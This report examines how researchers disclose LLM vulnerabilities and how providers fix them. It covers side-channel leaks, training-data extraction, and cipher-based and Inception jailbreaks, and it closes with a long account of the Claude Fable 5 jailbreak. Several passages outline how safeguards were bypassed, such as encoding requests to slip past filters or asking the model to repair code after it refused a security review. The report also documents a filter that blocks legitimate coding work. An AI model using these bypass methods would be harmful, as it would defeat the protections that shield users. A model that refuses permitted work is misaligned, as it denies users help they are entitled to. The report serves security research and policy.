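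The researchers projected their results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the target subject. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could identify between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The real false alarm rate would probably be higher, because the projection is based on a much smaller and less varied set of conversations. But an eavesdropper could also do better by collecting more data, so these results aren't an upper limit on the risk.

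McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025. They sent technical descriptions and supplied a proof of concept to companies that asked for one. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers refused to fix it, for various reasons, and several never answered repeated messages. The paper came out in November with the full code.

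It is unclear how many companies McDonald and Bar Or contacted. They write that they notified 28 providers, but they may have confused providers with models, since their results cover 28 models from 11 hosting companies. They also thank Meta, which hosted none of the tested models, so they evidently contacted some companies outside the 11. Four named companies made fixes, but nobody can calculate the share that did without a reliable total.

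The embargo lasted between four and six months, much longer than the usual deadlines. If the reports went out in mid-June, a 90-day deadline would have expired in mid-September, after the fixes by OpenAI and xAI, around the time of Mistral's, and before Microsoft's. A 45-day deadline would have expired before all four fixes. The companies might have worked faster with less time, as software vendors did, but the longer wait protected Microsoft's customers.

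Microsoft was the slowest of the four even though both researchers worked there. It rated the risk as moderate, which may explain the delay. Its security response centre also acted as an informal coordinator, helping to contact the other companies. Several companies ignored the messages even with this help, which most researchers don't have.

The case also gives some evidence that a direct report achieves more than publication alone. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and AI services, started adding random padding to its models' answers in March 2024, in response to an earlier attack of the same general kind. That attack and the defence had been public for more than a year when McDonald and Bar Or sent their reports, but OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding only after receiving the reports. The new attack also worked on some services that send several words at a time,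 which gave companies a further reason to act.

McDonald and Bar Or did not name the companies that refused or stayed silent. The paper's results show which models were vulnerable before any fix, but customers of the seven other hosting companies can't tell from it whether their provider rejected the report, ignored it or was still considering it. Naming the companies would have put more pressure on them, but it would also have told eavesdroppers where the attack still worked.

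The most detailed log concerns a jailbreak that encodes harmful requests and answers to hide them from a provider's filters. Rivasseau (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, then tried to contact all three companies.

| Provider | Report | Reply | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety email in April 2026 and again on 20 May; then emails to individual researchers | No meaningful answer from the safety address; one researcher promised to pass the report on | By 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which does not let users switch off its reasoning step |
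| OpenAI | Web form on 20 May | Answers within days; support staff sent the findings to the responsible teams | None recorded |
| Google | Reporting tool inside Gemini, twice on 20 May | None | By 5 June, Gemini 3 Flash seemed to give shorter and less detailed harmful answers |

OpenAI answered promptly, but Rivasseau records no change to its model. Google did not answer, yet its model appeared to improve. Whether a provider replies is therefore poor evidence of whether it has fixed the vulnerability, though a reply does show that someone has read the report, which helps the reporter decide when to publish.

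Rivasseau had advised Anthropic to make the reasoning step compulsory and hopes that the report influenced Claude Fable 5. The timing gives this little support, since the second email came only 20 days before 9 June. Rivasseau also notes that compulsory reasoning was already a trend, so Anthropic may have had other reasons for the design.

The evidence of an improvement at Google is also weak. Rivasseau measured success with five attempts per setting, and the original attack on Gemini worked all five times. Five successes in five attempts show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was above about 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The later observation was about how detailed the answers were and did not include a comparable count. Google may have fixed the vulnerability, made an unrelated update or changed nothing relevant.

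Anthropic's one useful reply came from a researcher whose address Rivasseau had found on a published paper. Getting that reply depended on one employee's goodwill. Writing to the researcher directly also bypassed whatever system the company used to track reports, so neither side could easily establish when the company had received the warning.

xAI and Google responded differently to different kinds of flaws. xAI fixed the side channel in August 2025, but in October sent only an automated reply about a universal jailbreak. Google changed its interface after Carlini and colleagues extracted part of a model, but did not answer Rivasseau. These responses fit the companies' written policies, which cover technical leaks but exclude jailbreaks.

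The reporters differed as well. Carlini and several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and McDonald and Bar Or could call on Microsoft's security staff. Rivasseau wrote alone from McGill University and used public forms. A provider's response may depend on the reporter's connections as well as on whether the flaw is a jailbreak or a data leak, and these cases can't separate the two effects. OpenAI did answer Rivasseau quickly, so a lone researcher reporting a jailbreak can sometimes get a response.

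### Jailbreaks posted in public and flaws nobody reported

Some people who find jailbreaks go straight to social media. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone could download. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator almost immediately announced a successful jailbreak on X. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in the models, so Pliny could have reported the jailbreak privately, with a chance of payment, but did not.

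An embargo would have achieved less here than for a hosted product, because OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies of the models. Companies that hosted the models also learned from the publication that the built-in safeguards were not enough.

In July 2026, Pliny announced that a technique would remain unpublished for a disclosure period. This differed from the previous year's public post and was closer to how security researchers work. The announcement alone does not establish that a provider received a usable report or fixed anything. To judge such an embargo, outsiders need to know who received the report, when they received it, and when the details will be published.

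Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, decided not to notify anyone about the jailbreaks in *ADVERSA*. An automated attacker held 15 conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and succeeded in four, three of them with its first message. Owiredu-Ashley noted that the techniques were already public and argued that they were not specific to these models.

In software security, people normally report a bug even when its type is well known. Programmers have known for decades how attackers slip commands into badly written database queries, but someone who finds this weakness in a product still reports it, because the maker may not know the product is affected. The same goes for a familiar jailbreak that works on a current model.

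Owiredu-Ashley's decision is easier to defend on practical grounds. The study held only one conversation for each combination of model and harmful goal, so it could not give the providers a reliable success rate. Rivasseau's experience also suggests that the providers might not have answered a report about well-known techniques. Still, reporting would have taken little effort, since there were three companies to contact and the logs already existed.

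Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts and the descriptions of two of the study's five harmful goals, but released the model that generated the prompts. Someone with enough computing power could use that model to produce new prompts. Other researchers can request the withheld material, so the restriction mainly stops casual copying.

### What researchers publish and withhold

Most of these teams published less than a complete working attack. In this approach, called partial release, researchers describe a flaw and the evidence for it but withhold the parts that would most help an attacker. They may hold those parts back until a fix arrives, share them only with selected people, or never release them.

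*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 ways in which AI systems can wrongly treat untrusted text as something to act on. Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested three commercial models and one running on a local computer between 20 August and 10 September 2025, and published the results on 3 November. Schwarz reports contacting the affected providers about each weakness observed, through their model feedback channels. If Schwarz reported each weakness after testing for it, the providers had at most 75 days' notice before publication, and at most 54 for any weakness found on the last day of testing.

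The public part contains the test procedure, the scoring rules, summary results and edited prompts. Some models had produced outlines of harmful programs, and Schwarz replaced details such as file locations and system commands with neutral labels. Readers can see how far a model went without receiving a program they could run. The order of steps is still visible, so the editing would hinder an experienced programmer less than a beginner.

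The restricted part contains the full transcripts. Affected providers can request them to reproduce the problem and test fixes, and peer reviewers can receive them in confidence. However, Schwarz has to decide who qualifies, and other researchers can't check the complete results.

Schwarz also offers reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal on the archive. The researcher adds a random string *r* to the archive *m* and calculates

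*c* = *H*(*m* ‖ *r*),

where ‖ means joining the two together and *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The researcher hands over *c* first. Anyone who later receives *m* and *r* can repeat the calculation and compare the result. If the researcher has altered even one character of the archive, the fingerprints will differ. The random string prevents someone who holds only *c* from testing guesses about the contents, which matters most when the sealed material is a single short prompt.

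A commitment proves that the archive has not changed since the researcher handed over *c*, but not that the transcripts are genuine, that a provider received them or that the attack works. Because *c* reveals nothing useful about the archive's contents, a researcher could safely publish it on the day of the private report. If someone else later announced the same jailbreak, the first researcher could open the commitment for an independent judge and prove they had it earlier. That would remove one reason for rushing to publish, the fear of losing credit during an embargo.

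| Researchers | From report to publication | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 90 days | The attack and its results | Details during the embargo |
| Carlini and colleagues | Published March 2024, after changes by OpenAI and Google | The method, its cost and the sizes of two older models | The extracted numbers, which they deleted, and the size of a layer in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
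| Zou and colleagues | Providers told before publication | The method and code | No part of the method |
| McDonald and Bar Or | Four to six months | The method, results for each model and full code | Names of companies that refused or did not answer |
| Schwarz | At most 75 days if the reports followed the tests | The procedure, edited prompts and summary results | Full transcripts, except for providers and reviewers |
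| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Nine to ten months | The jailbreak's existence, the company and the kind of harm | The method and the harmful answers |
| Rivasseau | At least 20 days after the reports of 20 May 2026 | The method, sample answers and a log of the reports | Code |
| *ADVERSA* | No report | Code, scores, conversation logs and the attacking model | Exact prompts and two of the five goals |

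Teams generally revealed more when providers had been able to change their products. Nasr and colleagues published their attack after giving OpenAI time to respond, and McDonald and Bar Or released everything needed to repeat theirs after four companies had made fixes. Researchers who found jailbreaks tended to withhold more. Zou and colleagues were the clear exception, releasing working code for a weakness they believed nobody could yet remove.

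Full release in the *Whisper Leak* case left customers exposed if their companies had refused to act or had not replied. Waiting longer would have helped them only if those companies were likely to change their minds. The attackers who concern McDonald and Bar Or most, such as governments and internet providers, could probably build the tool from the written description alone. The code was more useful to small providers that wanted to test their own defences than to these attackers, which favours releasing it on Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria.

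Rivasseau's decision to withhold the code is harder to assess. The paper describes the method step by step, and a competent programmer could rebuild the code from it. Rivasseau says the code will be safe to publish once fixes have made it useless, but with a jailbreak no one may ever be certain of that. Until the code is published, other researchers have to write their own version before they can check the results. Withholding code protects best when the written description is also general, as in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, but then readers have to take the finding largely on trust.

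Providers need more material than the public does. Rivasseau gave OpenAI a word-for-word transcript, and Schwarz prepared numbered experiments with full records for the affected companies.

### Cases that remain hidden

Outsiders mostly see cases that researchers chose to publish, and these may be unusual. Suppose providers answer half of all reports. If researchers publish 40% of the answered cases and 10% of the unanswered ones, 80% of published cases will include an answer. If they publish 10% of the answered cases and 40% of the unanswered ones, only 20% will, even though providers still answer half of all reports.

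A researcher whose provider has confirmed a fix can publish without misgivings and report a good outcome. One whose emails went unanswered may give up or publish in frustration. For example, a researcher complained publicly in late 2026 that a jailbreak called "Inception" still worked after Anthropic had marked it "resolved", according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). Other cases become known through outside events, as Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5 did when the US government intervened.

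Other cases are not public because they are covered by the NDAs in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology programmes. They may include some of the most serious reports and some of the fastest fixes.

The visible cases also overrepresent people who write papers. These people have a reason to keep records, because conferences increasingly ask about disclosure, and they can wait several months for a result to appear. An ordinary user who happens to find a jailbreak may send one message through the product and never mention it again. The published cases show that providers have sometimes fixed a reported flaw within about two months and have sometimes sent only an automated reply to a serious report, but they don't show how often either happens.

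## Whether reported attacks get fixed

An embargo protects people mainly by giving the provider time to fix the flaw. Few researchers have published tests of whether these fixes work, and most of those tests repeated the original attack, which is the easiest thing for a provider to block. Providers have blocked several attacks that depended on a specific feature of their systems, but some jailbreaks have kept working for months after they became public.

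### Blocking an attack without removing its cause

When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues disclosed their ChatGPT attack in 2023, they distinguished the exploit from the vulnerability. The exploit was one kind of request that made the model reproduce its training data. OpenAI could filter out such requests or train the model to refuse them. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised the text and that an attacker could make it depart from its trained behaviour. A filter changes neither of these facts, so a very different exploit may recover the same text.

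OpenAI began to block the original kind of request. In early 2024, security researchers at Dropbox reported in *Bye Bye Bye...* that a slight variation got past the block and extracted training data. They told OpenAI, which then blocked the variation too.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developer intends. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. Alignment had made the memorised text harder to reach but had not removed it. The paper continues the research behind the 2023 disclosure, so it is not an independent re-test of OpenAI's fix, but it supports the claim that blocking one exploit does not remove the underlying vulnerability.

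To remove the vulnerability, a provider would have to change what the model memorises, for example by deleting private or duplicated text from the training data and retraining. The provider is unlikely to finish this within a 90-day embargo, but may be able to block the exploit in that time.

Software engineers make a similar distinction. Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct only if it removes the root cause without breaking the program; stopping the original proof of concept is not enough. They cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. No comparable percentage exists for jailbreaks, but it would probably be much higher by the same standard.

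### The Inception jailbreak

The best-documented jailbreak report that went through a coordinator began in March 2025. David Kuszmar had found a jailbreak he called Inception, which used fictional scenarios to get around a model's safeguards, and Jacob Liddle had found another. The CERT Coordination Center contacted the companies and published its findings on 25 April in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Inception worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's. Liddle's worked on all but Meta AI.

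| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication | Response listed in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Called the report a traditional jailbreak |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | No statement |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | No statement |
| X | 8 April 2025 | 17 | No statement |

The first companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's standard 45 days, but X had less than three weeks. Microsoft is not on the list of companies, although the note names its Copilot as affected.

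The note's section on solutions also says that various companies provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreak, but its company list contains only DeepSeek's statement and gives the status of every other company as "Unknown". Some companies may have told CERT/CC about changes without supplying a statement for publication. Even so, readers can't tell from the note which services changed, when, or whether anyone tested them again.

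DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the supposedly confidential system information in the example was a hallucination and that nothing had leaked. It saw no vulnerability in the system's architecture, but promised to keep improving the model's defences. The list therefore records DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although the note names it among the affected services.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) considered the jailbreaks more significant than DeepSeek did. It rated each as low in severity on its own, but almost identical wording worked on many companies' models, which it took as a sign of a systemic weakness. DeepSeek was right that a jailbreak differs from a data leak, but eight separate blocks would still leave the common weakness in place, as CERT/CC argued.

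*How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), published in IEEE Spectrum on 14 July 2026, describes several weaknesses that Kuszmar found in nearly all major language models. He called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. According to iGuRu.gr, he had found seven jailbreaks while working with people at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

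The researcher tried Inception again four months after the article, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026, and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. By then, about 20 months had passed since CERT/CC notified the company. He told iGuRu.gr's readers, in effect, that even a simple list of banned prompts should have caught them. He also complains that Anthropic does not answer his reports. Anthropic has not publicly explained what "resolved" meant.

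If his account is right, Anthropic had not even blocked the exploit in the version he tested. There are several possible reasons:

- Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything, because it judged the answers harmless or passed the matter to another team.
- It may have fixed the model it offered at the time, and the weakness may have returned in a later one.
- It may have reduced the success rate without reaching zero. An attack that once worked nine times in ten and now works once in twenty can still succeed in a re-test.
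- It may have decided that blocking exact wording was pointless, since attackers can easily reword a prompt.

One successful attempt proves that an attack is still possible, but not which of these explanations is right. To determine that, outsiders would need the model versions, the change Anthropic made when it closed the report, and the number of attempts before and after that change. The last explanation is also hard to reconcile with the word "resolved", because a provider that leaves out a block it thinks is pointless has not resolved the problem.

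Software engineers call the return of an old weakness a regression. They guard against it by writing a test for each bug they fix and running all the tests before every release. A provider could do the same with reported jailbreaks. These tests would not reveal new variants, but they would stop a company from releasing a model that fails on prompts it received more than a year earlier.

### Other re-tests

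Another jailbreak lasted, as Inception did. A team at Ben-Gurion University found that it still worked on many leading chatbots more than seven months after it was discovered, Futurism reported. Publication had therefore not been enough to make these companies block it. The result is weaker evidence about private reports, since a company may respond differently to an email with evidence about its own model than to a technique circulating online.

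Other attacks have stopped working. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described a paper in which researchers extracted the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. All the providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and afterwards the researchers could not repeat "the same attacks", though a different method might still work. The weakness lay partly in how the providers had encrypted the reasoning, and engineers can change the encryption without retraining a model.

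The security company TrendAI examined a jailbreak that depends on an input option in some providers' programming interfaces. OpenAI and Amazon's model-hosting service had disabled the option, as had Anthropic for Claude 4.6. Disabling it is a stronger fix than blocking particular wording, because it stops every attack that needs the option. But models were still vulnerable through services that allowed it. Whether the jailbreak is fixed can therefore depend on the company that hosts a model as well as the one that trained it, and re-testing one service doesn't show whether another is safe from the attack.

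These cases fit the earlier disclosure records, in which providers did better with technical leaks than with jailbreaks. There are too few re-tests to measure the difference, and researchers are probably more likely to publish a re-test that embarrasses a company than one that finds an attack blocked.

Sometimes the researcher and the provider can't agree that there is anything to fix. According to CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that led to government action. Responding to a reported jailbreak of the same model, Anthropic told the press that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company also argued, SecurityWeek reported, that overcoming the model's refusals had not disabled its separate safeguards. A researcher may count a jailbreak as successful whenever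 the model complies, while the provider counts it only if the answer is dangerous. They will then disagree about whether a later version has fixed the problem, even if they test it with the same prompts.

### Filters trained on a few examples

Google considers fixing jailbreaks long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough for a fix. The main early experimental evidence on this question is *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well a defence adapts to attacks it has just encountered.

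The researchers assumed that a provider had seen only a handful of examples of each jailbreak technique. They had a language model write many similar attacks, a step they called proliferation, and used these to adapt five defences. The most effective was a classifier trained to recognise the generated attacks in users' messages. They tested it on fresh attacks made with the same techniques, and on altered versions that differed from anything in its training.

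With one example of each technique, the classifier cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered ones by a factor of more than 15. The researchers also tested the defences on ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection, because a filter could stop every attack by refusing every message, which would make it useless.

The difference between the two factors matters a great deal if an attacker can keep trying. If a jailbreak originally succeeds 60% of the time, a 240-fold reduction brings that to 0.25% and a 15-fold reduction brings it to 4%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 12% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one. The filter would still make the attack slower and more conspicuous, giving the provider more opportunities to close the attacker's account. It would protect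 people less well if a single dangerous answer could cause serious harm.

Anthropic researchers followed this work in January 2025 with *Constitutional Classifiers*, which trained filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. This makes the filters easier to update when someone discovers another attack, because the provider can revise the rules and generate new examples. On a set of artificial jailbreaks, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power.

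Human attackers did better than expected from the artificial tests. In a public challenge that February, four participants got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's defences have since become much harder to beat, as the 198,000 attempts described earlier showed, but the underlying weakness remains.

These experiments support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the speed of a response. A provider can train a filter much faster than it can retrain a large model, and one filter can cover many reworded versions of an attack. Google's claim is more convincing if it concerns a lasting repair. In *Rapid Response*, the researchers chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas real attackers can study a new filter and search for attacks it misses.

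But the need for long-term research is a poor reason to turn reports away. Rapid response needs examples of attacks, and a provider that doesn't accept them from outsiders has to find them through its own testing or wait until attackers use them. The method also gives reporters a reason to send several varied examples of a jailbreak. They might withhold some, as Transluce's policy allows, to test whether the filter blocks the technique or only the examples they sent.

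### How long software fixes take

Software researchers have measured repair times for years. Project Zero found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the vulnerabilities it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. For the Chrome browser, the average time from report to release between 2019 and 2021 was about 30 days. Engineers took about five of those days to write and publish a patch, and it reached users in a new version about 25 days later. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, the average was about 73 days, 61 of them between patch and release.

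Most of the delay in these two cases came from distributing the fix, a step that providers of hosted AI models largely avoid. A provider that can write a filter in five days could protect its users the next day. But the companies that fixed the *Whisper Leak* side channel took roughly two to four months, so central hosting doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Staff still have to read the report, decide that it matters and test a change that will affect every customer at once.

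Lbath and colleagues studied about 1,400 coordinated disclosures and more than 300,000 CVE records and found that the time from report to fix did not change noticeably in 2026, even though disclosures rose. AI might have sped up repairs by writing patches and slowed them by flooding maintainers with reports, and the two effects could have offset each other. The records may also be missing bugs reported in 2026 that are still unfixed, which would make recent repairs look faster than they are.

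Vulnerabilities in software built around AI models can also go unfixed after they are reported. Researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in products that use the MCP standard, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that vendors had released fixes for the five that the firm had identified publicly, but that many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have hurried the vendors, or the firm may have gone public with those five because the fixes were ready. Knowing when each vulnerability was reported would help to distinguish these explanations.

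### What a record of jailbreak fixes would need

No comparable series of fix times exists for jailbreaks. Most flaws in hosted systems receive no CVE entry, several providers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that track reports, and the NDAs in the biology bounties cover resolved jailbreaks as well as open ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how serious they are and how long the provider takes to fix them.

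A useful public record would include repeated measurements of whether a jailbreak still works, as well as dates, because there is no obvious day on which a jailbreak becomes fixed. A provider could install a filter on day 3, see attackers get around it on day 10, improve it on day 20 and release a vulnerable new model on day 60. Depending on the definition, the fix took three days, took 20 days or never happened.

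| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| When the provider received the report and when a person replied | How long the report waited before anyone examined it |
| Model version, product and hosting company | Whether two tests concern the same system |
| Successes and attempts with the original prompts | Whether the provider has blocked the exploit |
| Successes and attempts with variants the provider has not seen | Whether the block covers the technique |
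| The share of harmless requests refused before and after | Whether the provider stopped the attack by making the model less useful |
| The same tests on each later model | Whether the weakness has returned |
| Reports the provider rejected or has not resolved | How many cases the fix times leave out |

If a single prompt fails 300 times, testers can conclude that it rarely works, but not that a reworded version would also fail. If they draw 30 variants at random from a defined collection and all of them fail reliably, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the collection still works, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. That conclusion doesn't extend to techniques outside the collection.

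Measures of how quickly providers fix attacks also need to include unresolved reports. Suppose a provider receives reports of ten attacks, fixes four after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and has not fixed the other six after 100 days. The median time to fix is 25 days for the four fixed attacks but more than 100 days for all ten.

Statisticians have a standard way to handle reports that researchers have followed for different lengths of time, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It starts with 100% of reports unresolved. Each time a fix arrives, it multiplies that share by

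1 − *d*/*n*,

where *d* is the number of reports fixed that day and *n* is the number still open and under observation just beforehand. Suppose researchers follow five reports. The provider fixes one on day 10 and another on day 30. Researchers stop following a third on day 20 while it is still open, and the last two remain open on day 60. The estimated share still open is 4/5, or 80%, after day 10. After day 30 it is 80% × 2/3, or about 53%. This uses the third report for as long as anyone watched it, without guessing what happened later. It gives a misleading answer if researchers tend to stop following the hardest cases.

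Outsiders could build part of such a record by running a fixed set of jailbreaks on each public model every month. They would need permission, since the tests might otherwise breach the terms of service. The provider would see every prompt, so it could block the test set without improving its defences more generally. Testers would therefore have to keep writing new variants, check that they were as difficult as the old ones, and compare the results of the two.

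Providers are better placed to record fixes because they know when they changed a model or a filter, but they also have the most reason to choose a flattering definition of "fixed". Data on how quickly software vulnerabilities get fixed comes largely from organisations such as Project Zero, which record when they send each report and publish whether the vendor met the deadline. A group that regularly reports jailbreaks could do the same without releasing the prompts, by publishing only the dates, model versions and re-test results.

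## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report and the scoring of severity

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted the model over a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, and Anthropic shut it off for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new filter. Most of the dates for the jailbreak report and the fix are public because the government intervened. The parties still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for such cases.

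### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important software. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that it had tuned these safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

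Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 within days and found a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of all leading models were a concern.

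According to this account, Anthropic heard shortly before the government did. The details of Jassy's calls come from two people familiar with Amazon, and Anthropic's own timeline does not give the time the company received the report.

It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has shown whether those companies had found the same jailbreak, a different one or none.

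On Friday morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model. Administration officials told Cai and Haslett that they then had trouble reaching Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours urging the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to do so but no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly right if officials spoke to other executives before Amodei was available.

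The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison's (2026) script, which queried Fable 5 about once a minute, failed at 9:59 p.m.

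Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls over foreign access to Mythos a couple of weeks earlier. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have sped up a decision that parts of the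 government already favoured.

### Four assessments of the jailbreak

| Who | Evidence they had | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | Amazon's findings, which they say the NSA examined | The jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities in a uniquely capable model |
| Anthropic | Amazon's report and tests of other models | The jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new |
| Katie Moussouris | Amazon's report | The researchers had done ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak |
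| CNAS | Public accounts | The severity was unresolved, and the government needed a standing process |

Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who criticised NDAs, read the report at Anthropic's request. Willison quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said Anthropic was not paying her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

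Moussouris argued that defenders need a model to do exactly this, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic described the output differently in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledging that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Both descriptions may refer to the same script, because a test of a security fix often has to attempt the attack.

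Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

The report is weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have produced. Known and planted vulnerabilities are useful for testing whether a safeguard fails, because researchers can check the answers, but they don't show the most a model can do once the safeguard has failed. Officials may have worried that the same method would work on vulnerabilities only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed no such ability. To settle the question, testers would have to try the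 method on vulnerabilities that weaker models miss and report how often it worked.

The government has given outsiders little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the security concern and that the government had offered it only "verbal evidence". Anthropic had to work out which report the order was based on.

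Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts had called on the government in a letter to withdraw the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter shows that many experts opposed using export controls on such models but adds little about this jailbreak.

CNAS points to another jailbreak that deserves as much attention as Amazon's. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But if any jailbreak were grounds for withdrawing a model, Fable 5 would have failed that standard on the day of its release, as would its competitors.

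### The new classifier and its cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

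The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a false alarm rate, but Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an indirect measure. On Mercor's software engineering test, Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks at the first attempt, about 10 percentage points fewer than in June. The drop removed about half of its lead over the older Opus 4.8, which solved 45.3%. Fable 5's results on professional tasks outside programming hardly changed, which suggests that the classifier caused most of the drop.

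Moussouris had predicted this drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that attackers can use models without such filters. She had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. The classifier stops the technique partly by blocking requests that defenders would like to make, so the 99% figure contradicts her less than it seems to. The figure also covers only the method in the report, and Anthropic gave no figure for new variants.

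The fix took less than three weeks, much less than the repairs for the *Whisper Leak* side channel. Anthropic had an unusual reason to hurry because its newest product was offline until the government was satisfied.

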